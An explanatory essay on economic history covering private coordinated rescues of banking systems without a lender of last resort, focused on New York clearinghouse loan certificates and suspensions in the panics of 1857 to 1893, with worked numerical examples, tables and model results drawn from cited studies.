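# Private coordinated rescues of financial systems without a state lender

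## Why a panic calls for a lender, and what private firms can offer instead

In a private coordinated rescue, firms pool money, credit or guarantees to stop a failure from spreading, and no public body lends to the firms in trouble. The main cases are American. In the second half of the nineteenth century, New York banks lent to one another during panics through their clearinghouse, an association that settled the net amounts its members owed each other. In October and November 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan organized loans to trust companies, stockbrokers and the city of New York. In September 1998, a group of banks and securities firms put new capital into Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose collapse they feared would damage them all.

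Today a lender of last resort usually does this work. This is an institution, in most countries the central bank, that lends in a panic to borrowers nobody else will fund. How far private firms can replace it depends on what goes wrong in a panic.

### How a run ruins a solvent bank

Borrowers want money for years, while savers want to be able to withdraw theirs at any time. A bank serves both by funding long loans with deposits payable on demand, which works as long as savers do not all need cash on the same day. Diamond's Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (2022), gives an example in which 100 people each deposit 1. The bank invests the money in safe assets that return 2 per unit after two periods, but only 1 if the bank cashes them in after one. It promises each depositor 1.28 after one period or 1.81 after two. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank pays out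 32, and the remaining 68 units grow to 136, just enough to pay the other 75. If all 100 ask for their 1.28 after one period, the bank owes 128 but has only 100. It runs out of money after paying about 78 people, and the rest get nothing.

A depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore does best to withdraw too, even if they know the assets are sound. In a run, many depositors or lenders withdraw at once because they fear others will withdraw first. Diamond points out that any institution that borrows short-term and lends long-term can suffer a run, not just a bank, and gives the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the cryptocurrency Terra in 2022 as examples.

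In Diamond's example, a bank that cashes in its investment early recovers its original outlay. A bank that has to sell loans in a hurry usually recovers less. For example, a bank might have 10 in cash and 90 in loans, owe depositors 95, and have 5 of equity, the owners' own stake. If depositors withdraw 50, the bank can pay 10 from cash but must raise the other 40. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell 50 of loans. The last column shows the result if it borrows the 40 instead, ignoring interest.

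| | Before the run | After selling loans at 80 cents | After borrowing 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Deposits | 95 | 45 | 45 |
| Owed to the emergency lender | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Equity | 5 | −5 | 5 |

When the run began, the bank was illiquid, meaning it lacked cash that day, though it owned more than it owed. The sale left it insolvent, owing more than its assets were worth.

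Shleifer and Vishny (2010) argue in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* that buyers do not bid the price back up because the natural buyers are firms in the same line of business, which the same shock has usually hit and which cannot borrow either. Outsiders buy instead, and they offer less because they know less about the assets. In one study the paper reviews, distressed airlines sold used aircraft for 10 to 20 percent less than healthy airlines did, and in another, foreclosed houses sold at an average discount of 27 percent, so 80 cents is a plausible assumption. With securities, the losses also spread to other holders of the same assets, who have to mark them down. Their lenders then pull back or ask for more collateral, and these holders start selling too. A fire sale is forced selling of this kind, which pushes prices down and so causes losses to others.

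*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) distinguishes illiquidity from insolvency with two thresholds. A bank has deposits D, cash C and loans L, and each dollar of loans will eventually pay θ. The bank is solvent if θ is at least (D − C)/L. In the model, a bank that runs out of cash goes into receivership, where its loans lose a fraction ρ of their value, so a self-fulfilling run is possible whenever θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L). For the bank in the table, with ρ at 20 percent, the thresholds are 0.94 and 1.18. If its loans pay exactly their book value (θ = 1), the bank is solvent, but a run can still make it fail. If other banks lend against the loans, up to a share λ of their value, the upper threshold becomes (D − C)/(λL). With λ at 0.95, it drops to 0.994, below 1, and depositors no longer have a reason to run. Other banks can therefore prevent the run without a central bank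 if their loan is large enough and arrives in time.

Runs on solvent banks appear to have caused a minority of failures among American national banks before federal deposit insurance. Correia and colleagues found that the assets of a failed bank brought in, on average, 75 cents for each dollar it owed. They infer that runs on solvent banks accounted for 8 percent of failures if failure itself destroys no value, and for 22 percent if it destroys a fifth of the bank's value. Federal examiners named runs or lack of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 cases. A would-be rescuer who examined a failing bank was thus likely to find that it owed more than its assets were worth, and a loan would not close that gap.

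But these counts include only banks that failed, so they leave out solvent banks that survived a run. The same economists used newspapers to identify more than 4,000 runs between 1863 and 1934, some of them on strong banks, which rarely failed afterwards. They attribute this partly to private help: loans from other banks, fresh money from owners, and suspension, a decision by banks to stop paying out cash for deposits while other business goes on. If they are right, the share of solvent banks among the failures is low partly because private rescuers saved some, so the low share does not prove that rescuers were unnecessary. The size of this effect remains an open question, and the review lists the limits of private support in a run among the topics for future research.

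### Bagehot's rule, and the power to create money

The standard advice to a lender of last resort comes from *Lombard Street*, the English journalist Walter Bagehot's 1873 book on the London money market. Bagehot set two rules for whoever holds a country's last reserve of cash. First, the lender should charge a very high rate of interest, so that people who are merely nervous don't borrow and the reserve lasts. Second, it should lend at that rate on all good security, as much as the public asks for, because news that one sound borrower was refused will frighten all the others. The lender may refuse bad security, because Bagehot thought its owners were few and too afraid of exposure to make a panic worse.

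Ordinary bankers do not behave like this in a panic because they are, in Bagehot's words, "engrossed with their own liabilities". When the London firm of Overend, Gurney failed in May 1866, new borrowers could borrow against British government bonds only from the Bank of England. The Bank started with a reserve of £5.8 million and advanced £13 million within days.

In *Lender of Last Resort*, a 1989 history of the idea, Humphrey finds the argument for such a lender in the 1802 work of the English banker and economist Henry Thornton. A single banker who calls in loans makes his own bank safer and hardly affects the country. If the central bank did the same, it would shrink the money supply for everyone, so it must expand its lending while other banks contract theirs. It can do this because people accept its notes as final payment and it controls how many are issued. Humphrey calls this source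 of money "inexhaustible", and a credible promise to use it may end a panic before the central bank has lent anything.

Private firms have no source of new cash. They can move existing cash from a bank that has it to one that needs it, extend credit to one another, or share losses. Moving cash doesn't increase the total, so it is little use when depositors everywhere want more. If banks accept claims on each other in place of cash, as New York's clearinghouse members did with their loan certificates, they have more cash left for customers. But customers still want currency, and the credit depends on trust. Bagehot described how, in a severe enough panic, clearing could break down as creditors refused checks and insisted on banknotes, until one failure led to another along the chain of debts.

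Private firms can share losses, which an emergency loan does not do. A group that puts in capital or guarantees a debt can repair an insolvent firm. *Bank Failures* (2026), a summary by Correia, Luck and Verner on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, notes that targeted emergency lending in this century has never fixed a distressed banking system by itself, and that someone always had to restructure the balance sheets as well. Banks also tend to know which of their peers are sound. According to research reviewed in the summary, most banks lost deposits in the German crisis of 1931, but other banks withdrew theirs almost exclusively from those that later failed. This knowledge helps a rescuer choose which banks to save, but it also leads other banks to withdraw early from weak ones.

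Any rescuer, public or private, faces moral hazard, because those who expect to be rescued take greater risks. Thornton recognised this in 1802 and advised against saving banks from their own recklessness unless the consequences threatened to spread. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England, went much further after 1866. He called the view that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers who had tied up their own "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in banking. Some evidence supports the worry, though it concerns deposit insurance rather than emergency loans. Correia and colleagues describe a study of early state insurance schemes in America, which found that insured banks lent more during the farm boom of the First World War, ran down their cash and capital, and took heavy losses when crop prices fell.

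Bagehot's high interest rate makes firms pay to be rescued. Private rescuers have another reason to be strict, because they risk their own money. But the prospect of strict terms only weakly restrains a firm so entangled with its peers that they cannot afford to let it fail.

### A country without a lender, and the problem of who pays

The Second Bank of the United States, the country's central bank, closed in 1836 after President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter. The country then had no central bank for 77 years, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Story of U.S. Central Banking*.

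American reserves lay in three places. The Treasury held some and could at times use them, within limits, much as a central bank would. Private reserves were scattered among individuals, clearinghouses and many banks, most of which had few branches or none. European investors and central banks held the rest and had their own uses for it. No formal channel connected the three. The United States had major panics in 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893 and 1907, whereas Britain had no banking crisis after 1866, which Humphrey credits to the Bank of England's adherence to the classical rules. The contrast suggests that a lender helps, but it does not show what a lender alone would have achieved, because small banks tied to one district are fragile with or without a central bank.

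Someone had to bring the scattered reserves together, and this was a problem of incentives as much as of money. Financial stability is a public good, in that a bank that pays nothing towards it benefits as much as one that pays. Suppose that ten banks would each lose 3 if an eleventh failed, and that saving it costs 12. If they split the cost, each pays 1.2 to avoid losing 3. But a bank that stays out while the other nine go ahead avoids the loss and keeps its 1.2. And if nobody else contributes, no bank will spend 12 on its own to save 3. Free riding, or benefiting from a rescue without contributing to it, can therefore prevent a rescue that all ten banks want. Economists have since built formal models of who pays in such cases. Correia and colleagues, following the historian Elmus Wicker, see the problem in New York's record, where the clearinghouse coped well in 1873 but less well in later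 panics because members struggled to act in their common interest.

The problem would disappear if one of the ten banks stood to lose 15, because that bank would pay the whole 12 itself. Bagehot made a similar argument against directors who believed the Bank of England could safely refuse to lend in a panic. He wrote that other bankers kept their deposits there and would withdraw them before they let the Bank stand safe while they were ruined, so the Bank had to lend to protect itself. A private rescue is therefore most likely where one firm has a great deal at stake, or where the others can punish a refusal.

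### Three things the state may do

Governments have seldom stayed out of private rescues altogether, and what they did falls under three headings: lending, convening, and permitting breaches of law.

By definition, a rescue is not private if the government lends to the firm in trouble. Rescues in which public money goes to the rescuers are harder to classify. In 1907 the Treasury deposited $25 million in New York banks while Morgan was organizing his loans, so it is difficult to say how much the private money achieved.

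An official can convene the possible rescuers without contributing money. This can make free riding awkward, because everyone in the room sees who refuses to pay. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York convened rescuers in this way in 1998.

A government can also let firms do what the law forbids. In 1847 and again in 1857, British ministers sent the Bank of England what Bagehot calls a "letter of licence", which allowed it to exceed the legal limit on its banknotes. The Bank did so in 1857. American bank examiners gave banks similar leeway informally. Correia and colleagues write that no law authorized banks to suspend cash payments, yet examiners allowed suspensions and even encouraged them when they judged a bank's troubles to be temporary. This cost the Treasury nothing, but depositors had to wait for their money.

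## 1853 to 1873: how New York banks lent to one another through the clearinghouse

New York's banks founded their clearinghouse in 1853 to avoid carrying cash back and forth across the city. In later panics they also used it to lend to one another, with a kind of loan that grew out of how they settled checks.

### Exchanging checks

Hoag (2016), in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, explains clearing with an example of two banks. A customer of Bank A writes a $100 check to a customer of Bank B, so Bank A owes Bank B $100. A customer of Bank B writes a $300 check to a customer of Bank A, so Bank B owes Bank A $300. Without a clearinghouse, a porter has to carry $100 across town in one direction and $300 in the other. If the banks exchange their checks in one place, Bank B can settle both debts by paying Bank A the $200 difference.

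The same procedure works for any number of banks. At each clearing, a member brought the checks its customers had deposited and received the checks its customers had written. It then paid or collected only the difference between the two totals. The total owed by debtor banks always equalled the total due to creditor banks, so the clearinghouse manager only had to pass the money on. The clearinghouse had no capital and kept almost no money of its own.

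Clearing also exposed members to one another, because they accepted each other's checks at face value and a debtor bank could fail after the exchange but before it had paid. Members therefore screened applicants, examined each other's books and could expel a bank that broke the rules. An expelled bank would have had to collect its checks by hand again or find a member willing to clear for it. When a panic came, members already had information about one another and a way to punish a bank that refused to help.

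### A loan certificate from application to redemption

In a panic, Bank B might owe Bank A $200 and have sound loans, but need its cash for depositors. It could then pay with a loan certificate, an emergency note that the other clearinghouse members had to accept in place of cash.

The members first had to vote to issue certificates. They then appointed a loan committee, usually of five bank officers, which met every morning at the height of a panic. Bank B would bring the committee collateral, typically short-term business loans it had made, or stocks and bonds. The committee issued certificates for no more than 75 percent of the value of most collateral, a discount known as a haircut. For a $200 certificate, Bank B therefore had to pledge about $267. (New York's certificates actually came in units of $5,000 and $10,000.)

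At the settlement, Bank B handed in the certificate, and the manager gave it to Bank A. As a member, Bank A had to accept the certificate even if it would have preferred cash. Bank A could not spend the certificate outside the clearinghouse, but it could use it to pay another member, Bank C, on a day when it owed money.

Bank B paid interest to whichever bank held the certificate. At 6 percent, a common rate, the interest on $200 for 60 days was $2. If Bank A held the certificate for the first 20 days and Bank C for the next 40, Bank A received about 67 cents and Bank C about $1.33. The clearinghouse collected and distributed the interest but kept none of it. In some panics it charged a small commission to cover printing and overtime.

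To get its collateral back, Bank B had to retrieve the particular certificate that bore its name. *Clearing-House Methods* (Cannon, 1910), a survey by a New York banker who had served on the loan committee in 1907, describes the procedure. The borrower told the committee which certificates it wanted to retire, and the committee notified the holders that interest would stop on a certain date. The holders then had no reason to keep the certificates and sent them in. It is less clear how the holders received their cash, but Hoag thinks they most likely presented the certificates through the clearing, as if they were checks on the borrower.

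If Bank B failed before it repaid, the holder could recover the money first from the collateral and then from the failed bank's other assets. Under a joint guarantee, all the members shared any remaining loss. Suppose the $267 of collateral brought in only $160 and Bank B had no other assets. The members would then have to cover the remaining $40. They divided such losses in proportion to capital and surplus (the money their owners had put in plus retained profits), so a bank with 5 percent of the total would pay $2. Because of the haircut and the guarantee, Bank A did not have to judge Bank B's soundness itself before accepting its paper.

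Certificates also made it safer for a bank to keep lending. In another of Hoag's examples, the banks have suspended payments, and Banks A and B each make a new loan of $100. If each borrower pays someone who banks at the other bank, the two checks cancel and neither bank loses cash. But if both payments end up at Bank A, Bank B owes $100 at the next settlement. A bank that feared this might refuse to lend. With certificates, it could lend and postpone the payment.

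### The certificates of 1857 and 1860

Historians usually date the first loan certificates to 1857 or 1860, according to *Banking theories in the United States before 1860*. In the panic of 1857, the New York banks suspended payments in coin, and the clearinghouse's leaders worked out the strategy of expanding loans together so that the resulting checks would largely cancel. The clearinghouse also issued certificates for settling accounts, which Hometown Currency's *Clearing House Certificates* describes as backed by discounted local and state bank notes held by the members. American banks then issued their own paper money, so the members were using other banks' money as collateral.

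Cannon dates the first issue of clearinghouse loan certificates to November 1860. After Abraham Lincoln's election that month, coin flowed from New York to the South. Osborne, in *As specie flows South, New York banks agree to work in concert*, puts the loss at an estimated $3.5 million in ten days. Some of the best firms in the city could not borrow even at 24 percent. The clearinghouse's members agreed that any member bank could pledge its business loans, as well as federal and New York State securities, and receive certificates for 75 percent of their value at 7 percent interest. A bank could now use certificates backed by its ordinary loans to settle debts to other members, whereas in 1857 it had needed a stock of other banks' notes to pledge.

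The same agreement pooled the members' coin, which a committee could move from one bank to another. The first certificates went out on November 23, and the amount outstanding peaked at $6.86 million a month later. Cannon reports that business paper which had not sold at 20 percent soon found buyers at 7 or 8 percent. This is some evidence that the plan worked, but the improvement cannot be credited to the certificates alone because the members began sharing coin at the same time. The members issued certificates three more times during the Civil War.

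### The Panic of 1873

On September 18, 1873, Jay Cooke & Company, a leading merchant bank that had invested too heavily in railroads, closed its doors. Depositors ran on banks across the city, and on September 20 the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. The city's banks had lent $199 million, about 30 percent of it in call loans, loans to stockbrokers that the lender can demand back at any time. A bank short of cash would normally have called some in. If all the banks had done so, brokers would have had to sell shares into a falling market.

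The clearinghouse had 60 members, according to *United States*, a Yale New Bagehot case study of its response to the 1873 panic. On September 20 they voted unanimously to issue up to $10 million of certificates at 7 percent interest and to share any losses in proportion to their capital and surplus. They doubled the limit within days, and on September 27 promised to issue whatever amount was required. The amount outstanding peaked at $22.41 million in early October, and the clearinghouse committee cancelled the last certificate on January 14, 1874.

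Besides using the certificates, the members again pooled their reserves and stopped publishing figures for individual banks. Within days of the vote, they partly suspended cash payments. Country banks could still withdraw the money they kept in New York, but the city's depositors could take out only small sums in cash. For larger sums, they received certified checks payable through the clearinghouse.

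*Liquidity Reallocation and Run Resolution* (Anderson, Hachem and Zhang, 2023) uses the clearinghouse's minutes and ledgers to compare the 33 banks that took out certificates with those that did not. The table gives averages for each group.

| | Took certificates | Took none |
|---|---|---|
| Cash as a share of deposits, before the panic | 12.4% | 20.1% |
| Equity as a share of the balance sheet, before the panic | 25% | 35% |
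| Funds owed to other banks, as a share of the balance sheet, before the panic | 19% | 6% |
| Change in deposits, September 20 to October 21 | −33% | −14% |
| Interest paid on certificates | $8,877 | 0 |
| Interest received on certificates | $4,748 | $5,240 |

The borrowers had less cash and less equity than the other members, held more deposits from country banks, and lost far more deposits in the first month. In the last nine days of September, banks that owed more at the clearinghouse tended to receive more certificates, with a correlation of 0.8. The interest payments match what the banks would have owed if they had used every certificate issued, so no bank seems to have borrowed merely for show.

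Moen and Tallman's *Close but not a Central Bank* (2013) reports, from the loan committee's minutes, that only a little over half the members borrowed in 1873. The National Bank of Commerce, one of the six largest, borrowed nothing. The Bank of North America, a smaller member, borrowed an amount equal to nearly 60 percent of its loans. Moen and Tallman suspect that banks borrowed to meet their own needs rather than to steady the system, and the ledgers that Anderson and colleagues studied support this view. Cannon, by contrast, wrote that before 1907 almost all members took certificates whenever any of them needed to, as a patriotic gesture that also hid the weak ones.

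The lenders had good reason to be reluctant. The rate on the best business paper rose from around 7 percent in the summer to 12.5 percent in September and 17 percent in October. A bank that had to accept a certificate was lending at 7 percent when it could have earned much more elsewhere. New York's banks charged roughly the rate of the calm months before the panic, not the high rate Bagehot recommended. The haircut made borrowing somewhat more expensive, but the rules were strictest for the lenders. On September 24 the members resolved to expel any bank that did not take full part. The Chemical National Bank refused to accept certificates, and the clearinghouse suspended it for three months. The threat of expulsion largely prevented free riding, at least among members.

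Reserve pooling was harder on the strong banks than certificates were, because it paid them nothing. O. M. W. Sprague, an economist who wrote a history of these panics in 1910, thought pooling was needed because seven large banks had attracted country banks' deposits by paying interest and then did not have enough cash when the country banks wanted their money back. Banks that paid no interest agreed to pool because they expected the clearinghouse to ban interest on deposits afterwards. It did not, and the members never pooled their reserves again. Sprague also thought that cautious banks had come to resent supporting riskier ones. Certificates required a similar sacrifice but paid the lender interest, which may be why the members kept using them.

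Accounts differ on how well this worked. Cannon says that the first issue of certificates, together with the government's promise to buy bonds, ended the worst of the panic in less than three days. But according to Yale New Bagehot, the members' holdings of legal tender fell from $33.8 million on September 20 to $15.8 million by September 24 and $5.8 million by October 14. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised national banks, concluded in 1884 that the certificates had come too late to restore confidence. Anderson and colleagues note that borrowers and non-borrowers alike ended the panic with about the same ratio of cash to deposits as they had at the start, and take this as a sign that the certificates had moved cash to where it was needed. This is weak evidence, because they measured the final ratio on December 6, more than a month after the worst was over,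 and cash could have returned by then for other reasons.

At least one clearinghouse member failed during the panic, although its creditors lost nothing, and no member failed once the certificates were in use. Firms outside the clearinghouse got much less help. The stock exchange asked the clearinghouse to guarantee brokers' overdrafts and allow ten days' grace on call loans, but its committee refused because it thought the risk to the banks was too great. A long depression followed the panic.

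The government did not lend to the banks in trouble, but the Treasury did buy bonds for about $13 million. By Sprague's account, most of the money went to savings banks, which hoarded it. Financial History (2025) quotes President Ulysses S. Grant as saying that no government effort would succeed unless the banks cooperated. Federal law required New York's national banks to hold cash equal to 25 percent of their deposits and other debts to the public. The banks ignored this requirement during the panic, and no one enforced depositors' contractual right to cash.

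### Who was the lender?

Cannon defined loan certificates as temporary loans made by the associated banks to their members, and people at the time often spoke of the clearinghouse as a lender. In 1985 the economist Gary Gorton went further and described the members as uniting into something like a single firm during a panic. Hoag traces the cash and argues that the clearinghouse only organized loans between its members.

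In the example above, Bank A was the lender. It went without a $200 payment it would otherwise have received that day, which let Bank B keep the money, and it collected the interest. The clearinghouse had no $200 to lend, and if it had been the lender, it would have collected the interest itself. Hoag also finds no evidence that the members ever guaranteed each other's debts in general, as the parts of one firm would. In 1873 they pooled their reserves and guaranteed the certificates, but the certificates were only a small part of what they owed.

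The clearinghouse's joint guarantee seems to have covered only the eventual repayment of certificates. A modern futures clearinghouse guarantees more: when one side of a contract defaults, it pays the other side on schedule and bears the loss itself. Hoag looked for this kind of protection in the case of the Metropolitan National Bank, which failed in November 1884 with about $5 million of certificates unpaid. The clearinghouse held some of the bonds pledged as collateral until at least September 1885 in the hope of a better price. The last certificates were redeemed only in September 1886, and the banks that held them went without their money in the meantime. Hoag searched the clearinghouse's minutes and found no sign that it had raised money from its members to repay the holders sooner, or even to keep up their interest.

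Hoag's account fits the movement of cash better than rival accounts do, but a certificate was an unusual interbank loan. Members could not refuse to lend, every borrower paid the same interest rate, and the lender could change from one day to the next. The clearinghouse also let banks borrow without revealing their weakness to competitors, as they would have done by asking them for loans directly, because only its officers knew who had applied for certificates.

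If the members were the real lenders, the help a bank received should be measured by its net borrowing (the certificates it took out minus those it held), not by the amount it took out alone. A bank that borrowed $100,000 of certificates and accepted $150,000 from other banks had lent $50,000 on balance. Hoag found that about a quarter of the banks that borrowed in 1884 and 1893 were net lenders. Studies that count these banks as borrowers misclassify providers of help as recipients.

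In 1873, the 33 borrowing banks paid an average of $8,877 each in interest and received $4,748 of it back. More than half of their borrowing had therefore come from within their own group, and the banks that took no certificates supplied the rest.

### Why forced lending can beat a market

Anderson and colleagues built a model to compare the certificates with a market in which banks lent to one another voluntarily at agreed interest rates. New York banks had no formal market of this kind in 1873. They relied instead on calling in loans to brokers, which worked less well, so the economists treat their estimate of the gain from the certificates as a lower bound.

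Each bank in the model has deposits of 1, cash of c and loans of z. The loans earn interest at a rate r if the bank holds them to maturity but bring in only 75 cents on the dollar if it liquidates them early. A share ρ of depositors need their money immediately. The rest can wait, but they do so only if they believe their bank could survive even if every depositor withdrew at once. To pass that test, a bank must be able to borrow the missing 1 − c from other banks and repay it, with interest at the market rate i, out of its loans:

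(1 − c)(1 + i) ≤ (1 + r)z

The least cash with which a bank can avoid a run is therefore

c* = 1 − (1 + r)z / (1 + i)

If the banks' average cash is at least ρ, the market can move it to where it is needed and no bank has to fail. If average cash is below ρ, some banks must fail because there is not enough to pay all the depositors who need their money. Competition for the scarce cash then causes more failures by driving up i, which raises c*. A bank that could just have survived at the lower rate can no longer afford to borrow enough, and its depositors run. Each borrower ignores the effect of its borrowing on the others. The failing banks also pay out their remaining cash to their own depositors, so other banks cannot use it.

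Capping the interest rate alone would not help, because banks would then want to borrow more cash than others were willing to lend. Loan certificates make up the difference by forcing banks to lend. In the model's best arrangement, the clearinghouse issues certificates only to banks strong enough to survive. These banks use the certificates to pay the checks they owe, and the other banks must accept them. A bank that is going to fail must pay the checks it owes in cash but accept certificates for the checks it is owed, so its cash moves to banks that can still be saved. This works only if banks owe each other enough in checks. When the surviving banks have more cash, the interest rate can be lower and fewer banks fail.

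Anderson and colleagues assumed that members' cash ranged evenly from 6.8 to 31.1 percent of deposits, averaging 18.9 percent. Loans earn 4 percent and amount to 93.2 percent of deposits. Because there is no direct record of ρ, they set it at 21.2 percent, which makes the model's best rate for certificates match the 7 percent the clearinghouse actually charged. In an ordinary market, the rate would have been 9.4 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to these figures. Welfare is the banks' cash plus what borrowers produce with their loans, per dollar of deposits.

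| | Interbank market | Loan certificates | Best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate between banks | 9.4% | 7% | – |
| Least cash needed to avoid a run, as a share of deposits | 11.4% | 9.4% | – |
| Share of banks that fail | about 19% | about 11% | none |
| Welfare | 1.108 | 1.130 | 1.159 |

In the model, clearinghouse certificates raise welfare by 2 percent, almost half of the largest possible gain. Pooling all reserves produces the same gain, so by these figures the members lost nothing when they gave up pooling after 1873.

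The 2 percent is the gain that a well-designed system of certificates could have produced, and the clearinghouse's own system differed from that design in at least two ways. In the model, the weakest banks receive no certificates, whereas in 1873 the borrowers tended to be the members with less cash and less equity. Banks in the model also pay the full value of their checks in cash or certificates, but New York's banks settled only the net balance, so they had less to pay with certificates. The model does explain why compulsion can help even when every bank is free to lend and none acts foolishly.

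### What suspension added

The members had cash worth 18.9 percent of deposits, but depositors needed 21.2 percent, so on these figures certificates alone could not have saved every bank. Yet no member failed once the certificates were in use, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to the partial suspension of payments. Withholding figures on individual banks, the other possible explanation, would by itself have led to runs on all of them in the model, because with so little cash in the system depositors would not have trusted an average bank.

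Country banks held about 36 percent of deposits, and the calibration implies that they wanted to withdraw about 23 percent of their money. When the clearinghouse stopped most withdrawals by the city's own depositors, the cash needed at once fell to about 8.3 percent of deposits (0.36 × 0.23). The members held cash equal to 18.9 percent of deposits, which was more than enough because the certificates allowed it to reach the banks that were short.

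The size of the shortage depends heavily on the calibration. Anderson and colleagues derived ρ from the clearinghouse's interest rate using the part of the model that applies when cash is scarce, so the calculation was bound to show a shortage. When they assumed that every bank had an extra 5 percent of deposits in cash, the implied need rose by more than 5 points. But cash does seem to have been short. By the clearinghouse's own figures, its members lost more than four-fifths of their legal tender between September 20 and October 14, even though they restricted withdrawals for most of that time.

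Suspension helped the banks at the expense of depositors who needed their money. In the model, it improves on certificates alone only if these depositors lost less than 22.5 cents for each dollar they could not withdraw. The currency premium, the extra amount people paid in bank checks for a dollar of cash, is one sign of their loss. It reached 5 percent by September 29, which suggests that suspension was worthwhile. But the premium reflects the losses only of people who found a broker willing to sell them cash. If a fifth of the affected depositors could not get any and lost the full value of their money, the average loss would exceed 22.5 cents, and suspension would have done more harm than good.

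## 1884 to 1893: two panics contained and one that ended in suspension

The New York clearinghouse issued loan certificates in three more panics before 1900. Its members kept paying cash in 1884 and 1890 but stopped in August 1893. Wicker therefore classes 1884 and 1890 as incipient panics and 1893 as a full one.

The Comptroller of the Currency thought the outcome depended on speed. He blamed the clearinghouse for acting too late in 1873 and praised it for acting promptly in May 1884. The panic of 1893 counts against this explanation, because the members voted for certificates while the panic was still largely confined to other parts of the country, yet suspended payments seven weeks later. The table combines Yale New Bagehot's case studies of 1884 and 1890 with Moen and Tallman's figures for 1893. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) gives the number of failures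 among members and the date of the suspension.

| | 1884 | 1890 | 1893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fraud and speculation at a few New York firms | A broker's failure, after trouble in London | Bank runs in the interior, fears for the gold standard |
| Vote to issue certificates | May 14, the day a large member closed | November 11, the day the broker failed | June 15 |
| Certificates issued | $24.9 million | $16.65 million | $41.5 million |
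| Most outstanding at once | $21.9 million | $15.2 million | $38.3 million |
| Members that borrowed | 20 of 63 | 24 of 66 | 38 of 70 |
| Members that failed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Figures for each bank withheld | 1 week | 16 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Suspension | None | None | August 3 to September 2 |

### The Metropolitan National Bank

On May 6, 1884, the brokerage firm of Grant and Ward failed and brought down the Marine National Bank, which had lent heavily to the firm. The clearinghouse examined the Marine, found misconduct and too few good assets, and announced that it would not help. A week later the Second National Bank closed briefly after news that its president had misappropriated about $3 million. On May 14 the Metropolitan National Bank closed amid rumors of fraudulent speculation in railroad shares, which the Comptroller never confirmed.

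About two-thirds of the Metropolitan's deposits belonged to other banks, so its failure would have tied up their money. It owed $575,000 at the clearinghouse that day and could not pay. A committee of examiners reported that the bank's capital was intact, the clearinghouse members voted unanimously to issue certificates, and the bank reopened the next morning.

The rescue did not stop the run. According to Gorton and Tallman, the Metropolitan had deposits of $8.42 million on May 10 and still had $7.4 million on May 17, two days after it reopened. Deposits then fell to $1.7 million by May 31 and $1.2 million by June 21. Meanwhile it borrowed up to $7.54 million in certificates, slightly more than the roughly $7.2 million of deposits it lost, so the other members had in effect replaced the depositors as its creditors.

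Moen and Tallman put this debt at 68 percent of the bank's loans, so the loans must have totaled about $11 million. The clearinghouse normally lent no more than 75 percent of the value of collateral, so the Metropolitan would have had to pledge about $10 million of assets, which left it little to borrow against. It went into voluntary liquidation in November.

The Metropolitan was probably not sound, despite what the examiners said in May. Yale New Bagehot considers it insolvent by June. Gorton and Tallman argue that the clearinghouse aimed to keep the bank open until the panic had passed, and it did. The failure of the Atlantic State Bank in Brooklyn suggests how the delay may have protected other banks. The Atlantic was not a clearinghouse member and relied on the Metropolitan as its correspondent to handle its New York business. It closed on the same day as the Metropolitan, and the state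 declared it insolvent a week later.

The other members could afford to help because cash was plentiful. One banker told the *New York Times* that there was "more money than we know what to do with". When the Treasury secretary, Charles Folger, offered to repay $10 million of government debt a month early, the newspaper ran the headline "Laughing at Secretary Folger". Six banks took 89 percent of the certificates, and no clearinghouse outside New York issued any.

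### A broker fails in November 1890

The next panic began in London. On November 7, 1890, the Bank of England unexpectedly raised its interest rate from 5 to 6 percent. It had just learned of distress at Baring Brothers, a large investment bank heavily exposed to a crisis in Argentina. The public did not find out for another week. On November 11 the New York brokers Decker, Howell & Co. ran out of cash, owing $1.4 million to the Bank of North America. That bank was then $900,000 short of what it needed to settle at the clearinghouse.

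J. P. Morgan brought together the presidents of nine banks, and each bank lent the Bank of North America $100,000 against securities. The nine banks formed a small consortium, a group of firms that jointly funds one rescue. Later the same day, the clearinghouse voted to issue certificates. On November 12 the Bank of North America took $900,000 of them and repaid the nine banks, which spread the risk across all the clearinghouse's members.

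The clearinghouse had issued $16.65 million of certificates by December 22, and 24 of its 66 members borrowed. They paid 6 percent interest plus a commission of a quarter of a percent a month, or about 9 percent a year in all. According to Yale New Bagehot, only 18 banks failed nationwide during the panic.

The Treasury also helped contain the panic of 1890. Between July 19 and November 1 it had spent $99 million buying back its own bonds, almost six times the value of the clearinghouse certificates. Moen and Tallman think the rescue's success relied heavily on this money. But the Treasury had used up most of its surplus before Decker, Howell failed, and the Comptroller wrote the next year that a lack of confidence had done more harm than a shortage of cash. Most plausibly, the Treasury's purchases left the banks with enough cash for a modest issue of certificates to work.

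### The summer of 1893

In 1893 the trouble started in the interior, where banks under pressure drew on the money they kept in New York. Newspapers also reported fears that the Treasury would run out of gold and the country would have to leave the gold standard. The New York clearinghouse stopped publishing figures for each bank on June 17 and issued its first certificates on June 21.

Certificates could not meet this demand, because country banks wanted cash, and any cash a member sent them left the city. By early July the members together held less than the legal minimum of 25 percent of deposits in reserves, and by August 11 they were $16 million short of it. Sprague, the historian of these panics, thought the uneven drain had forced the suspension. A few large banks held most of the country banks' money and must have lost far more cash than the average, and the members had stopped pooling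 their reserves after 1873.

Nobody announced the suspension, but around August 3 some large banks began to refuse requests for currency and sharply reduced their shipments of it to the interior. When large banks stop paying out cash, other banks stop receiving cash deposits and soon have to follow. Savings banks enforced a clause that let them demand notice of withdrawals, commonly 30 days for sums over $100 and 60 days for sums over $300. Customers could still pay by check, and the banks continued to clear checks among themselves.

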